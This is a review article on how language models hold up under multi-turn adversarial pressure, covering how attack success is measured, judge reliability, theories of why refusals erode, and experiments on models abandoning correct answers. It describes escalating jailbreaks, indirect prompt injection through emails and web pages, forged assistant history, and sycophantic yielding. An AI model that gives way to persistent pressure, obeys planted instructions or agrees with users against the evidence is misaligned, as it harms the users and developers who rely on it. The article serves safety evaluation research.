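# Resistance of language models to sustained adversarial manipulation over many turns

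## What sustained manipulation is and how resistance is measured

Sustained adversarial manipulation is a persistent attempt to get a language model to do something it should refuse or to abandon a correct answer. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting how the text they are given continues. An attacker may repeat a request, argue, build up to a goal over a long conversation, or leave hostile text where the model will read it. Researchers measure resistance by staging attacks and counting how many succeed. Published success rates range from under 1% to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers count.

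Suppose a restaurant owner asks an assistant to write a five-star review from an invented customer. The assistant declines and offers to draft a note inviting real customers to write reviews. The owner asks again, and the assistant declines again. When the owner complains that it is being unhelpful, the assistant apologises but still declines. The owner then asks for just an opening sentence, and the assistant writes one. In the fifth message, the owner asks for the rest of the review, and the assistant writes it.

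That exchange has five turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. (Some studies count messages and replies separately and refer to depth.) A single-turn test would have ended at the first refusal and counted it as a success for the model, while a multi-turn test continues past it. The owner was also an adaptive attacker, meaning a person or program that chooses each message based on the last reply.

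### How a conversation reaches the model

The assistant reread turn one when it wrote its fifth reply, rather than remembering it. Software developers reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its API as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise treats each request as independent. OpenAI can store the history on its servers, but it still bills the earlier text as input at every turn. Anthropic has a trial feature that also keeps the history for a few minutes between requests, so the developer doesn't have to resend it.

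A model's context is all the text it has available when it writes its next reply. At turn five, the context contains the request, the assistant's refusals, the complaint, the assistant's own opening sentence and the new demand. The model itself is the same as at turn one, so if it answers differently, the cause is either the added text or the randomness with which models usually choose their words.

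The conversation history a model reads may not be genuine. Anthropic lets developers insert assistant messages that the model never wrote. Researchers use such messages to start a model partway through a prepared conversation, and a hostile developer could use them to make it look as if the model had already agreed. The history may also be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, its models accept at most a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and in very long conversations the system can replace the early parts with a summary. The system also normally drops the model's earlier reasoning, the intermediate thinking that some models write out before they reply. A model's refusals may therefore remain in the history without the reasoning that led to them. Some OpenAI models can carry their earlier reasoning forward.

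A model normally keeps nothing after a conversation ends, unless it has a memory feature. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that can shape later replies, so hostile text in one of them may reappear in another session.

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and developers then train it further on how to behave, which includes when to refuse. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) names the two main methods for this later training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of replies people prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide much of the feedback. Both methods teach the model tendencies to help and to refuse, but neither guarantees refusal, because a well-chosen message can bring the two tendencies into conflict.

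### Four failures and their adversaries

A model yields when it adopts a position because the user pushes it, with no new evidence. For example, a model correctly says that a train leaves at 9:40, the user insists on 10:40 without giving a reason, and the model apologises and agrees. The user need not be hostile and may simply be mistaken. Researchers often attribute yielding to sycophancy, a trained tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that its extent varies with the task and the training.

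The restaurant assistant broke a safety rule, which researchers call a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, the user is an adversary in the full sense because they want something the model's developer has prohibited.

Persona drift, a model's gradual movement away from the character and rules its developer gave it, can happen without an adversary. Owiredu-Ashley found a clear case by accident while building an automated attacker, a language model meant to talk other models into harmful replies. In early trials of 30 turns, the attacker began to lose its purpose after about 15, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking its target for thoughtful insights. The target had only answered politely, often to refuse. This attacker had learned only from single-message examples, so these turn counts don't indicate when other models would drift.

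The remaining failure is acting on planted text. Many models now work as agents that read email, browse the web and run code for a user. A stranger can put instructions into an email or web page, and the agent may follow them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts a user's mail and, on a stranger's instruction, marks an urgent contract deadline as read. The adversary is a third party and the user is the victim. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to agents receiving the developer's instructions and outside data as one input. The broader term, context poisoning, covers planted falsehoods as well as planted commands.

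Attackers who use planted text can persist across chats rather than within one. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers could not send a second message in the same chat, so those who failed rewrote the text and tried it in a new one.

### How a test is built

A scripted attacker sends every model the same messages in the same order. This makes the test easy to repeat and treats all models alike, but the attacker cannot exploit weaknesses that a model's replies reveal. Attacks fitted to the target can succeed far more often. CAISI found that the strongest standard planted-text attack succeeded 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Specialists then wrote new attacks against that model and tested them on held-out tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. For newer models too, a low success rate against standard attacks may only reflect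 earlier exposure to those attacks.

Owiredu-Ashley's completed test used an attacker model with extra training to keep it from refusing to write attacks. GPT-4, in the same role, had declined about 85% of such requests. The attacker pursued five forbidden goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten turns for each pairing of goal and model. Three judge models rated each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full, usable compliance). The attacker received the replies but not the ratings. An attack succeeded when at least two judges gave a 4 or a 5.

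The attacker succeeded in four of the fifteen conversations. Three of those successes came on the first message, so a single-turn test would have caught them too. A multi-turn success rate includes such cases unless the researchers exclude them. The attacker also refused to write an attack three times, always against Gemini, so Gemini faced no attack on those turns and appears more resistant as a result. One conversation per pairing is too few to draw firm conclusions about any of the three models.

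The turn limit matters because a model that would give in at turn twelve counts as resistant in a ten-turn test. The number of retries also matters. When CAISI ran each of five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### One set of conversations, several rates

The usual summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what it should refuse. Some multi-turn studies instead report a safe-response rate, the share of replies at a given point in the conversation that a judge labels safe. The attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In this invented example, a tester tries five forbidden requests in two separate conversations each, allows five turns per conversation, and stops as soon as the model gives way.

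| Request | First conversation | Second conversation | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | gives way at turn 3 | holds | 8 |
| B | holds | gives way at turn 1 | 6 |
| C | gives way at turn 4 | holds | 9 |
| D | holds | gives way at turn 2 | 7 |
| E | holds | holds | 10 |

The tester sent 40 messages and four of them worked, a rate of 10% per message. The model failed in four of the ten conversations, a rate of 40% per conversation. For four of the five requests, at least one of the two tries worked, a rate of 80% per request. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per message is close to the hazard in statistics, which is the chance of failure at this turn given none so far. The rate per request is closer to how often a determined person can expect to get what they ask for.

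Real studies show the same spread. Owiredu-Ashley's four successful attacks were 26.7% of conversations but only about 3.6% of the roughly 112 replies that the judges scored. In the planted-text competition, Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successful attacks. These were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, because participants could see an attack's result before submitting it for judging. Per-chat rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. All 13 models failed at least once, so the rate counted by model was 100%.

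Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how this misleads in practice in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An earlier study had judged one attack better than another because it succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31%. But the first attack had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the second attack's rate was based on one reply per request. A request that works once in a hundred tries will almost certainly work at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B, a model with a reputation for safety. They sent each request 50 times with randomness set high, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in another study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

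### Who decides that an attack worked

An answer key is enough to check for a wrong departure time. For planted text, a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action, as one did in 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios. Broken safety rules are harder to judge. For example, it is unclear whether the restaurant owner succeeded at turn four, with one sentence, or only at turn five. Most researchers leave such questions to an automated judge, which can be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier that spots harmful text, or another language model with written instructions.

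*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on adversarial testing, of which 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. It then applied eight judges from that literature to the same 520 replies from Llama 3. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. On one judge's five-point scale, counting only the top score instead of scores of 3 and above cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Two judges gave opposite results on whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was the weaker model, although only one of the two gaps was statistically significant. One of these judges had missed fake news and fake reviews, and the other had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

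*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results for automated judges. People labeled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). Four other judges did little better than chance on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from that set.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges gave the same verdict on 928 of 1,040 replies, nearly always that the attack had failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* sampled only replies that a judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judges do well on the easy replies, which are the majority, but when few attacks succeed, the measured success rate depends on the replies they disagree about.

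Longer tests increase the risk of a false alarm because the judge has more replies to assess. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag nearly 10% of harmless ten-turn conversations. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on thousands of tries had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. On *MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn benchmark, two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same models. Using several judges helps expose the problem, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results under more than one because it found only moderate correlation between them. However, agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were nearly unanimous but wrong on some kinds of request.

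### Why rates from different studies do not line up

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate describes a model together with the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and the sampling. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that developers apply across the leading models. Comparing a ten-turn rate from one laboratory with a best-of-25 rate from another is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, an analogy from Chouldechova and colleagues.

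Using the same judge for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which both models give way exactly half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies. The measured rates are 46% for one model, where the judge tends to miss successful attacks, and 60% for the other, where it tends to count failed attacks as successes.

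Very high and very low attack success rates also need careful interpretation. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models cannot be used to tell them apart. Kaur calculates that zero failures on 520 prompts barely helps distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from one that fails once in 2,000.

Comparisons within a single study, with the same attacker, limits and judge, are more reliable, especially when the gap is large. Wan and colleagues compared an attack that adds a string of characters to the request with one that suppresses the refusal signal inside the model. The second scored higher with all eight judges, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

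## Theory: how a long hostile conversation could change a model's answers

A model that refuses a request at turn one may comply at turn twenty because the user has had twenty tries, or because the earlier turns have changed what the model is likely to write next. Researchers have proposed several ways that earlier turns could have this effect. The proposals differ in what they imply for the hazard, which is the chance that the model complies now, given that it has refused so far.

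### Repetition alone

A longer conversation makes at least one failure more likely, even if the earlier turns have no effect on the model's answers. Because a model's word choice is partly random, it has some chance p of giving way each time the user asks. If p stays the same, the chance that the model holds for n turns is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, the model has a 40% chance of failing by turn 10 and a 92% chance by turn 50. A model that has held for 49 turns still has a 95% chance of refusing at turn 50, the same as at turn 1.

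Small risks also add up over many turns. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each turn, its chance of failing at least once is about 5% over 50 turns but 63% over 1,000, which is more messages than most people would send but easy for a program.

If only the number of attempts mattered, an attacker would be as likely to succeed with fifty messages in one conversation as with one message in each of fifty conversations. The other explanations all predict some difference between the two.

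### The conversation as evidence about the speaker

A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and it tends to continue a text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it. A page of legal prose makes more legal prose likely. Similarly, a transcript that appears to show an assistant complying with harmful requests could make another compliant reply likely.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, quantifies this. The assistant in the transcript could be one that complies or one that refuses. Each turn has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its text would be with a complying assistant than with a refusing one. The posterior odds that the assistant is the complying kind are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio for every turn so far.

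If the prior odds of a complying assistant are 1 to 10,000 and each turn doubles them, the probability of a complying assistant is 0.3% after five turns. It reaches 9% at turn 10, passes 50% at turn 14 and exceeds 99% at turn 20.

A refusal left in the context lowers the odds of later compliance. If each hostile message doubles the odds and each refusal halves them, they stay the same. If a refusal cuts them by only 30%, they grow by a factor of 1.4 per turn and become even at turn 28 instead of turn 14. Once the model has complied even slightly, as the restaurant assistant did in its opening sentence, its own words start to raise the odds too.

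The weak point in this account is the ratio for the user's messages. A hostile message is evidence about the assistant only if hostile users and compliant assistants tend to appear together in the text the model learned from. Training a model on many dialogues in which assistants stay firm with hostile users could lower that ratio to 1 or below. The odds would then depend mainly on the model's own replies, which are all refusals until the first failure.

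### A theorem about prompts that always exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same idea into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved, and they give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Before any prompt, the ill-behaved source has a weight α in the mixture, and α is greater than zero.
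- Whatever text comes first, the ill-behaved source has an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two sources stay distinguishable. However much text the ill-behaved source has already produced, its next sentence favours that source over the other by more than β on average, where β is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

Under these assumptions, for any small margin ε, some prompt brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. This prompt is at most (1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] sentences long.

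The first term is the odds calculation again. If α is one in 10,000 and β is ln 2, a ratio of 2 per sentence, then ln(1/α)/β is 13.3 sentences. A margin of 0.1 brings the total to 19. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, training that made the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer would add only about ten sentences. Picking the best of several replies has a similarly limited benefit, because the extra length grows with the logarithm of the number of replies.

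A second theorem covers conversations and makes further assumptions about how much the evidence varies between sentences and which source is more likely to write a bad sentence. The attacker needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt because the model's early replies probably come from the well-behaved source and strengthen it. With the values Wolf and colleagues estimated, the guarantee requires roughly 1.5 to 3 hostile sentences to offset each sentence the model writes. This goes against the common idea that spreading an attack over many turns makes it stronger.

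Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, generated sentences with it and fed them to the original. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length they had calculated from fitted values of α and β. Instructing the model to behave well in an ordinary system prompt (a developer's opening instructions) delayed the change by about one sentence. The version of the model without safety training had a β a fifth as large. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out, though they leave that as a conjecture.

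The theorem does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely, and the prompt length it gives no longer holds if the two sources become more alike as the text gets longer. Real models are not divided into two sources, and an attacker cannot draw sentences from the ill-behaved one, although the test suggests that a specially trained copy can be used instead. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, whereas harmful instructions may be pages long. It also does not account for safeguards a developer can add around the model, such as filters, message limits and monitors that end a conversation. The theorem does show that making a bad behaviour rare is not enough, on its own, to stop an attacker from eliciting it.

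### Fading instructions

When a model computes its next word, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier word in the context a weight, and the weights add up to one. The system prompt and everything after it share that fixed total. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 200-word system prompt would get 20% of the total in a 1,000-word context and 2% in a 10,000-word context.

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight turns. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. At each turn they swapped in a test question, and a short program scored how well the reply followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's,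 even though the partner was not trying to cause this.

They then tracked attention in the smaller Llama 2 7B. In the attention unit they plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Simple dilution cannot explain this, because it would also shrink the share during a reply. They offer a geometric explanation in which the model's own words stay within a narrow region of its internal representations, while words from someone else widen that region and leave the original instructions with less influence. They proved this only for a simplified model.

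Li and colleagues call it a hypothesis that fading attention causes drift, since they had observed only that the two occur together. Artificially increasing attention to the system prompt made the model follow its instructions more reliably, which supports the hypothesis. Newer models drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 14 turns in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD. Reinserting the full instructions reduced drift by 35–38%, but each reminder lasted for only one reply, so the result does not show how much of the drift came from fading attention.

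In this account, the model pays less attention to earlier text as the conversation grows, but its trained refusals are stored in weights that don't change during the conversation. Fading attention should therefore weaken a rule that appears only in the system prompt, such as an instruction to discuss only the company's products, more than it weakens a trained refusal. Attention should also fade in long friendly conversations, since the mechanism doesn't depend on hostility.

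### Trained agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then pushes the assistant towards replies the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this process increases agreement with a user's false belief.

In its ideal form, the training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(s × r), where r is the reply's reward and s is the strength of the training. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The training makes agreement more likely exactly when e^(s × r) is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply scores g higher than every correcting reply, and the training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(s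 × g).

If that factor is 3, a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training will agree 43% of the time afterward, but a model that agreed 0.1% of the time will agree only 0.3% of the time. Training amplifies an existing tendency, so a model that was confident of the right answer barely changes. Even when replies that correct the claim score higher on average, strong training can increase agreement if a few agreeing replies have exceptionally high scores.

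The bias comes from the people who compare replies, who may prefer the reply that sounds more supportive or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

To see how common the bias is, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first answer. For each, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and slightly more often when the user asked "are you sure?" than when the user only suggested an answer. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the questions where it had the higher average score and fell on the others. So training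 on human preferences pushed towards agreement on a minority of these questions and towards correction on the rest.

The mathematics treats the whole conversation as a single prompt and has no separate term for its length. Length matters because a user who hints at a position in turn one and insists on it by turn four can give the model a clearer position to agree with. Once the position is clear, repeating it should have little further effect. The theory is also compatible with the distinction *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) draws between giving up an answer the model can reach and deferring to the user on a problem it cannot solve. The theory does not directly cover jailbreaks, and would extend to them only where a reward model scored compliance above refusal.

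### A tipping-point formula

Two physicists at George Washington University have tried to calculate when a model's output turns bad. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) derived a first formula from how a single attention unit works. They developed it further in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), and the journal *Patterns* published a version in October 2026.

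The formula represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. Let A be the prompt, B an acceptable output and D an undesirable one. The dot product of two vectors, written A·B, is large when both are long and point in similar directions. Attention blends the vectors of everything written so far, and the next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with the blend.

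If A·D is larger than A·B, the output is bad from the start. Otherwise the model produces B, which then joins the blend. If B·B is larger than B·D, each good output makes the next one more secure. But B·D can be the larger of the two, for instance when D is a longer vector that points in nearly the same direction as B. Each good output then pulls the blend towards D, and the output turns bad after n* good ones:

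n* = [(A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × e^((A·B − B·B)/T), rounded up

T is a constant that depends on the model's design. In a longer conversation, each earlier piece of text adds its own term. With the vectors from Johnson and Huo's illustration, T set to 1 and a prompt that appears twice, the formula gives two good outputs before the change. Two added pieces of text that lean towards D reduce this to one, and two that lean away from D increase it to four.

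In Wolf and colleagues' theorem, each refusal by the model makes the next more likely, but here, under the right conditions, each acceptable output brings the failure closer.

There is little evidence that the formula applies to long conversations. The 2026 preprint reports tests on six models that are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always predicting an immediate bad output would have been right in 13. Its advantage therefore comes from three cases, and at most five could have tested a delayed change. The tests also counted outputs within a single reply to a single prompt, not conversation turns. In two cases, the vectors classified sentences like "the Earth is not flat" as bad outputs because they did not capture the negation. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*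 reports a score of 19 out of 21 for the formula in the published version, on seven small, older models.

In UA.News' *Physicists propose formula for detecting undesirable AI responses*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the formula reduces a complex system to one small component and leaves out safety training. Johnson replied that advanced systems work on the same principles and that the tests had included models with billions of parameters. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) does compare a related threshold with models of up to 12 billion parameters, but its derivation leaves out word order and assumes one attention unit per layer. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could separate B and D so well that the output never turns bad, but they argue that a new topic or a hostile prompt could bring the danger back. Neither side has yet tested this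 directly on a modern assistant.

### What each account predicts for the hazard

| Account | Hazard as a hostile conversation goes on | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | Flat | Fresh conversations fail as often as later turns |
| Conversation as evidence | Rises if hostile text outweighs the model's refusals, falls if the refusals outweigh it | Deleting earlier refusals makes failure more likely |
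| Fading instructions | Rises, mainly for rules found only in the system prompt | Long harmless conversations have the same effect |
| Trained agreement | Rises while the user's position becomes clear, then levels off; stays near zero where the model is confident | Failures cluster on questions the model is unsure about |
| Tipping point | Low, then a sudden jump; or high from the start; or always low | The timing depends on what the text says more than on the number of turns |

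More than one of these mechanisms may operate at once. The hazard in a set of pooled conversations can also fall even when no model becomes more resistant during a conversation. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 10% per turn and the other half have none. The overall hazard starts at 5%, but it falls to 2.8% by turn 10 and 1.2% by turn 20 because the vulnerable conversations fail and drop out. By turn 50, just under half of the conversations have failed, compared with 92% if every conversation had a constant hazard of 5%.

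This sorting tends to lower the hazard over time, so a rising hazard is harder to produce by accident. The hazard can still rise without the model weakening if an adaptive attacker improves with practice or saves the strongest message for last. To tell whether the model weakened or the attacks got stronger, researchers can send the last message on its own in a fresh conversation and see whether it works as often.

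## Scripted experiments: do models give up correct answers under repeated pressure?

A scripted attacker cannot improve with practice or save a message for the right moment, so neither can explain why a model fails late in a conversation. Researchers have used scripts mainly to test whether a model adopts a wrong answer when the user insists on it for several turns. Recent models almost never give up a simple fact this way, but they often adopt the user's answer to problems they cannot solve.

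In September 2026, Yang and colleagues put 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. They switched off reasoning mode, so the models replied without writing out intermediate thinking. Each conversation had four turns. The first contained only the question, and in the other three the user pushed one fixed answer in increasingly direct words. Where the question had a correct answer, the pushed answer was wrong. The user either only repeated the pushed answer or added one of eight fallacious arguments or four emotional appeals. The results differed little across these 13 kinds of pressure.

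Two judge models labeled every reply, and the main analysis used only replies on which they agreed. The judges only had to compare each reply with the pushed answer and, where there was one, the correct answer. In a sample of 120 agreed labels, 118 matched the majority choice of three human annotators. A model counted as yielding in a conversation if it gave the pushed answer at the end but not at the start.

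### The cost of checking a claim

Yang and colleagues expected yielding to depend on how hard the user's claim is to check, which they call the claim's verification cost. For a logic puzzle, this cost is the smallest number of clues that together rule the claim out.

In this invented example, a nurse, a baker and a pilot live in three houses in a row. Each owns a different pet: a cat, a dog or a parrot. There are four clues:

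1. The nurse lives in the left-hand house.
2. The baker lives immediately to the right of the nurse.
3. The dog lives in the right-hand house.
4. The nurse owns the parrot.

If the user insists that the nurse owns the cat, clue 4 alone refutes the claim, so its verification cost is one. If the user insists that the baker owns the dog, the verification cost is three, because refuting the claim requires all three of the other clues. Clues 1 and 2 put the baker in the middle house, and clue 3 puts the dog on the right.

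The puzzles in the experiment had three to seven houses and up to 33 clues. Each puzzle came with a shallow question, where one clue was enough to refute the wrong answer being pushed, and a deep question, where refuting it took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues. The other questions in the experiment ranged from plain facts to matters of taste.

| Type of question | Example of what the user pushes | Yielding, all eight models | Range across models |
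|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored facts | The capital of France is Lyon | 1.3% | 0–3.6% |
| Shallow puzzles | An answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% | 0–20.0% |
| Linear equations | A wrong set of values | 6.4% | 0–15.0% |
| Deep puzzles | An answer that 4 to 16 clues refute | 29.7% | 10.5–57.8% |
| Unknowable quantities | An exact number of stars in a small galaxy | 8.0% | 0–35.6% |
| Contested policy | One side of the abortion debate | 13.1% | 0.4–51.4% |
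| Personal choices | A warm bath rather than a slow walk | 77.0% | 38.6–99.5% |

Every model yielded more often on the deep questions than on the shallow questions about the same puzzles, so the length of the clue list cannot explain the difference. The rate of yielding reached 48.0% when refuting the answer took 12 or 16 clues.

Deep questions are also harder to solve, so the puzzles alone do not show whether the difficulty of solving or of checking matters more. The linear equations help separate the two, because solving eight equations with eight unknowns takes a lot of work, but putting the pushed values into almost any one of the equations shows that they are wrong. Models yielded as rarely on the equations as on the shallow puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of the equation systems on its first attempt, yet it ended with the pushed answer in only 1.2% of those conversations.

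The 77.0% for personal choices does not measure lost accuracy. If someone asks whether to have a bath or go for a walk, then says they prefer the bath, a model that agrees may be giving reasonable support. On contested policy and unknowable quantities, agreement goes against the neutrality and truthfulness that developers usually train for. The wide ranges suggest that this training worked much better in some models than in others.

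### Deferring and giving up an answer

Each puzzle question appeared in 13 conversations per model, one for each kind of pressure, and the first turn was always the same. For each conversation, Yang and colleagues counted the question as one the model could solve if at least 80% of its first answers in the other twelve were correct, and as one it could not solve if at most 20% were.

On deep puzzles, models yielded in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) about questions they could solve and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) about questions they could not. Claude Sonnet 5 alone yielded in 1 of 80 conversations about questions it could solve and in 13 of 24 about questions it could not, so the difference is not just due to weaker models being more agreeable.

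A model may yield because pressure overrides an answer it can work out, or because it cannot solve the puzzle and has only the user's confident claim to go on. In the second case, its mistake is endorsing the claim instead of admitting that it cannot tell. The two failures probably need different remedies. Training a model to stand firm could help with the first, while the second calls for a better ability to check claims. Reasoning mode eliminated yielding on the puzzles in both models that Yang and colleagues retested.

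A model can give the right answer once without knowing it. When models happened to start with the correct answer to a deep puzzle they usually got wrong, they later yielded in 27 of 70 conversations (38.6%), about as often as when they started with a wrong answer (34.7%). Many studies select questions that a model has answered correctly once and count every later change as an abandoned correct answer. Some of those first answers will have been lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice tests.

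### Immediate or gradual yielding

In 84.0% of the 2,453 conversations that ended in yielding, the model first adopted the pushed answer after one push. It took two pushes in 9.3% and all three in 6.6%. If each push had the same chance of success, each would account for about a third. Just over half of these conversations were about personal choices, and in those the models nearly always yielded at the first push. The published rates imply that models also first yielded at that point in about two-thirds of the rest.

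The chance that a model yields to a push, given that it has held out so far, therefore falls steeply after the first one. This may be partly because the conversations most prone to yielding drop out first. The fall also fits the trained-agreement account, in which repeating a position has little further effect once the position is clear.

A clinical study seems to show the opposite. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) took 216 multiple-choice medical questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and repeated the same objection for ten rounds. GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in 22.7% of conversations when the objection was plain disagreement, and in 16.0% when the objection named a wrong answer. The first change came on average between rounds 4.5 and 6, depending on the objection. Zhu and colleagues conclude that continued pressure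 can gradually weaken a correct decision.

The averages do not show that the models weakened gradually, because a small, constant chance of changing in each round would spread the changes almost evenly over the ten rounds and put the average first change at about round 5.4. Another of their tests also suggests a fairly constant risk. A single message telling GPT-4o that it was wrong and naming another answer overturned 1.2% of its correct answers. Ten independent attempts at that rate would overturn 11%, not far below the 16.0% observed over ten rounds. GPT-4o's risk of giving up a correct answer may therefore have stayed the same or risen slightly from round to round.

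Differences in test length and counting explain some of the contrast with Yang and colleagues. Their test ended after three pushes, so it could not detect later yielding, and it counted only conversations that ended with the pushed answer. The clinical study counted any change, however brief. Under plain disagreement, the conversations in which GPT-4o changed its answer averaged about four switches, but when the user named a wrong answer, there was usually just one. These differences cannot explain all of the contrast, because a constant chance of yielding at each push would still have spread the yielding evenly over three pushes.

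The age of the model is a weaker explanation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but it does not always change its answers late. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) pressed it for three turns and found that the first turn had the most effect. Newer models are also not always firm on clinical questions. In the clinical study, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 39.8% of its correct answers when told that three physicians unanimously disagreed, but only 2.8% when told that one did.

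The remaining possible explanation is the difference in tasks. GPT-4o answered about 71% of the clinical questions correctly without help, so it could probably work out many of the answers it was defending. Yang and colleagues included many questions on which a model has no firm answer and may give way at once. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which is hard to do from the text alone. A single contradiction turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 13–27.5% of trials, which fits this explanation. These figures are uncertain because the reported switches imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, while the reported fall is 6.3. Running the ten-round script on easy and hard questions with the same recent models would better test the task explanation.

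### Wrong answers with no named speaker

When a model changes its answer after hearing from several people, researchers often say it gave in to peer pressure. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether this change requires people at all. They asked six small open models a multiple-choice question, inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again. They varied who appeared to be giving the wrong answer but kept the answer itself the same.

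| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the numbered people did, and the expert panel's rate was only 13 percentage points higher than the bare assertion's. In a follow-up, two of the models also gave up correct answers without repetition. One unattributed line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, and six identical lines overturned 74.7%. With named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six.

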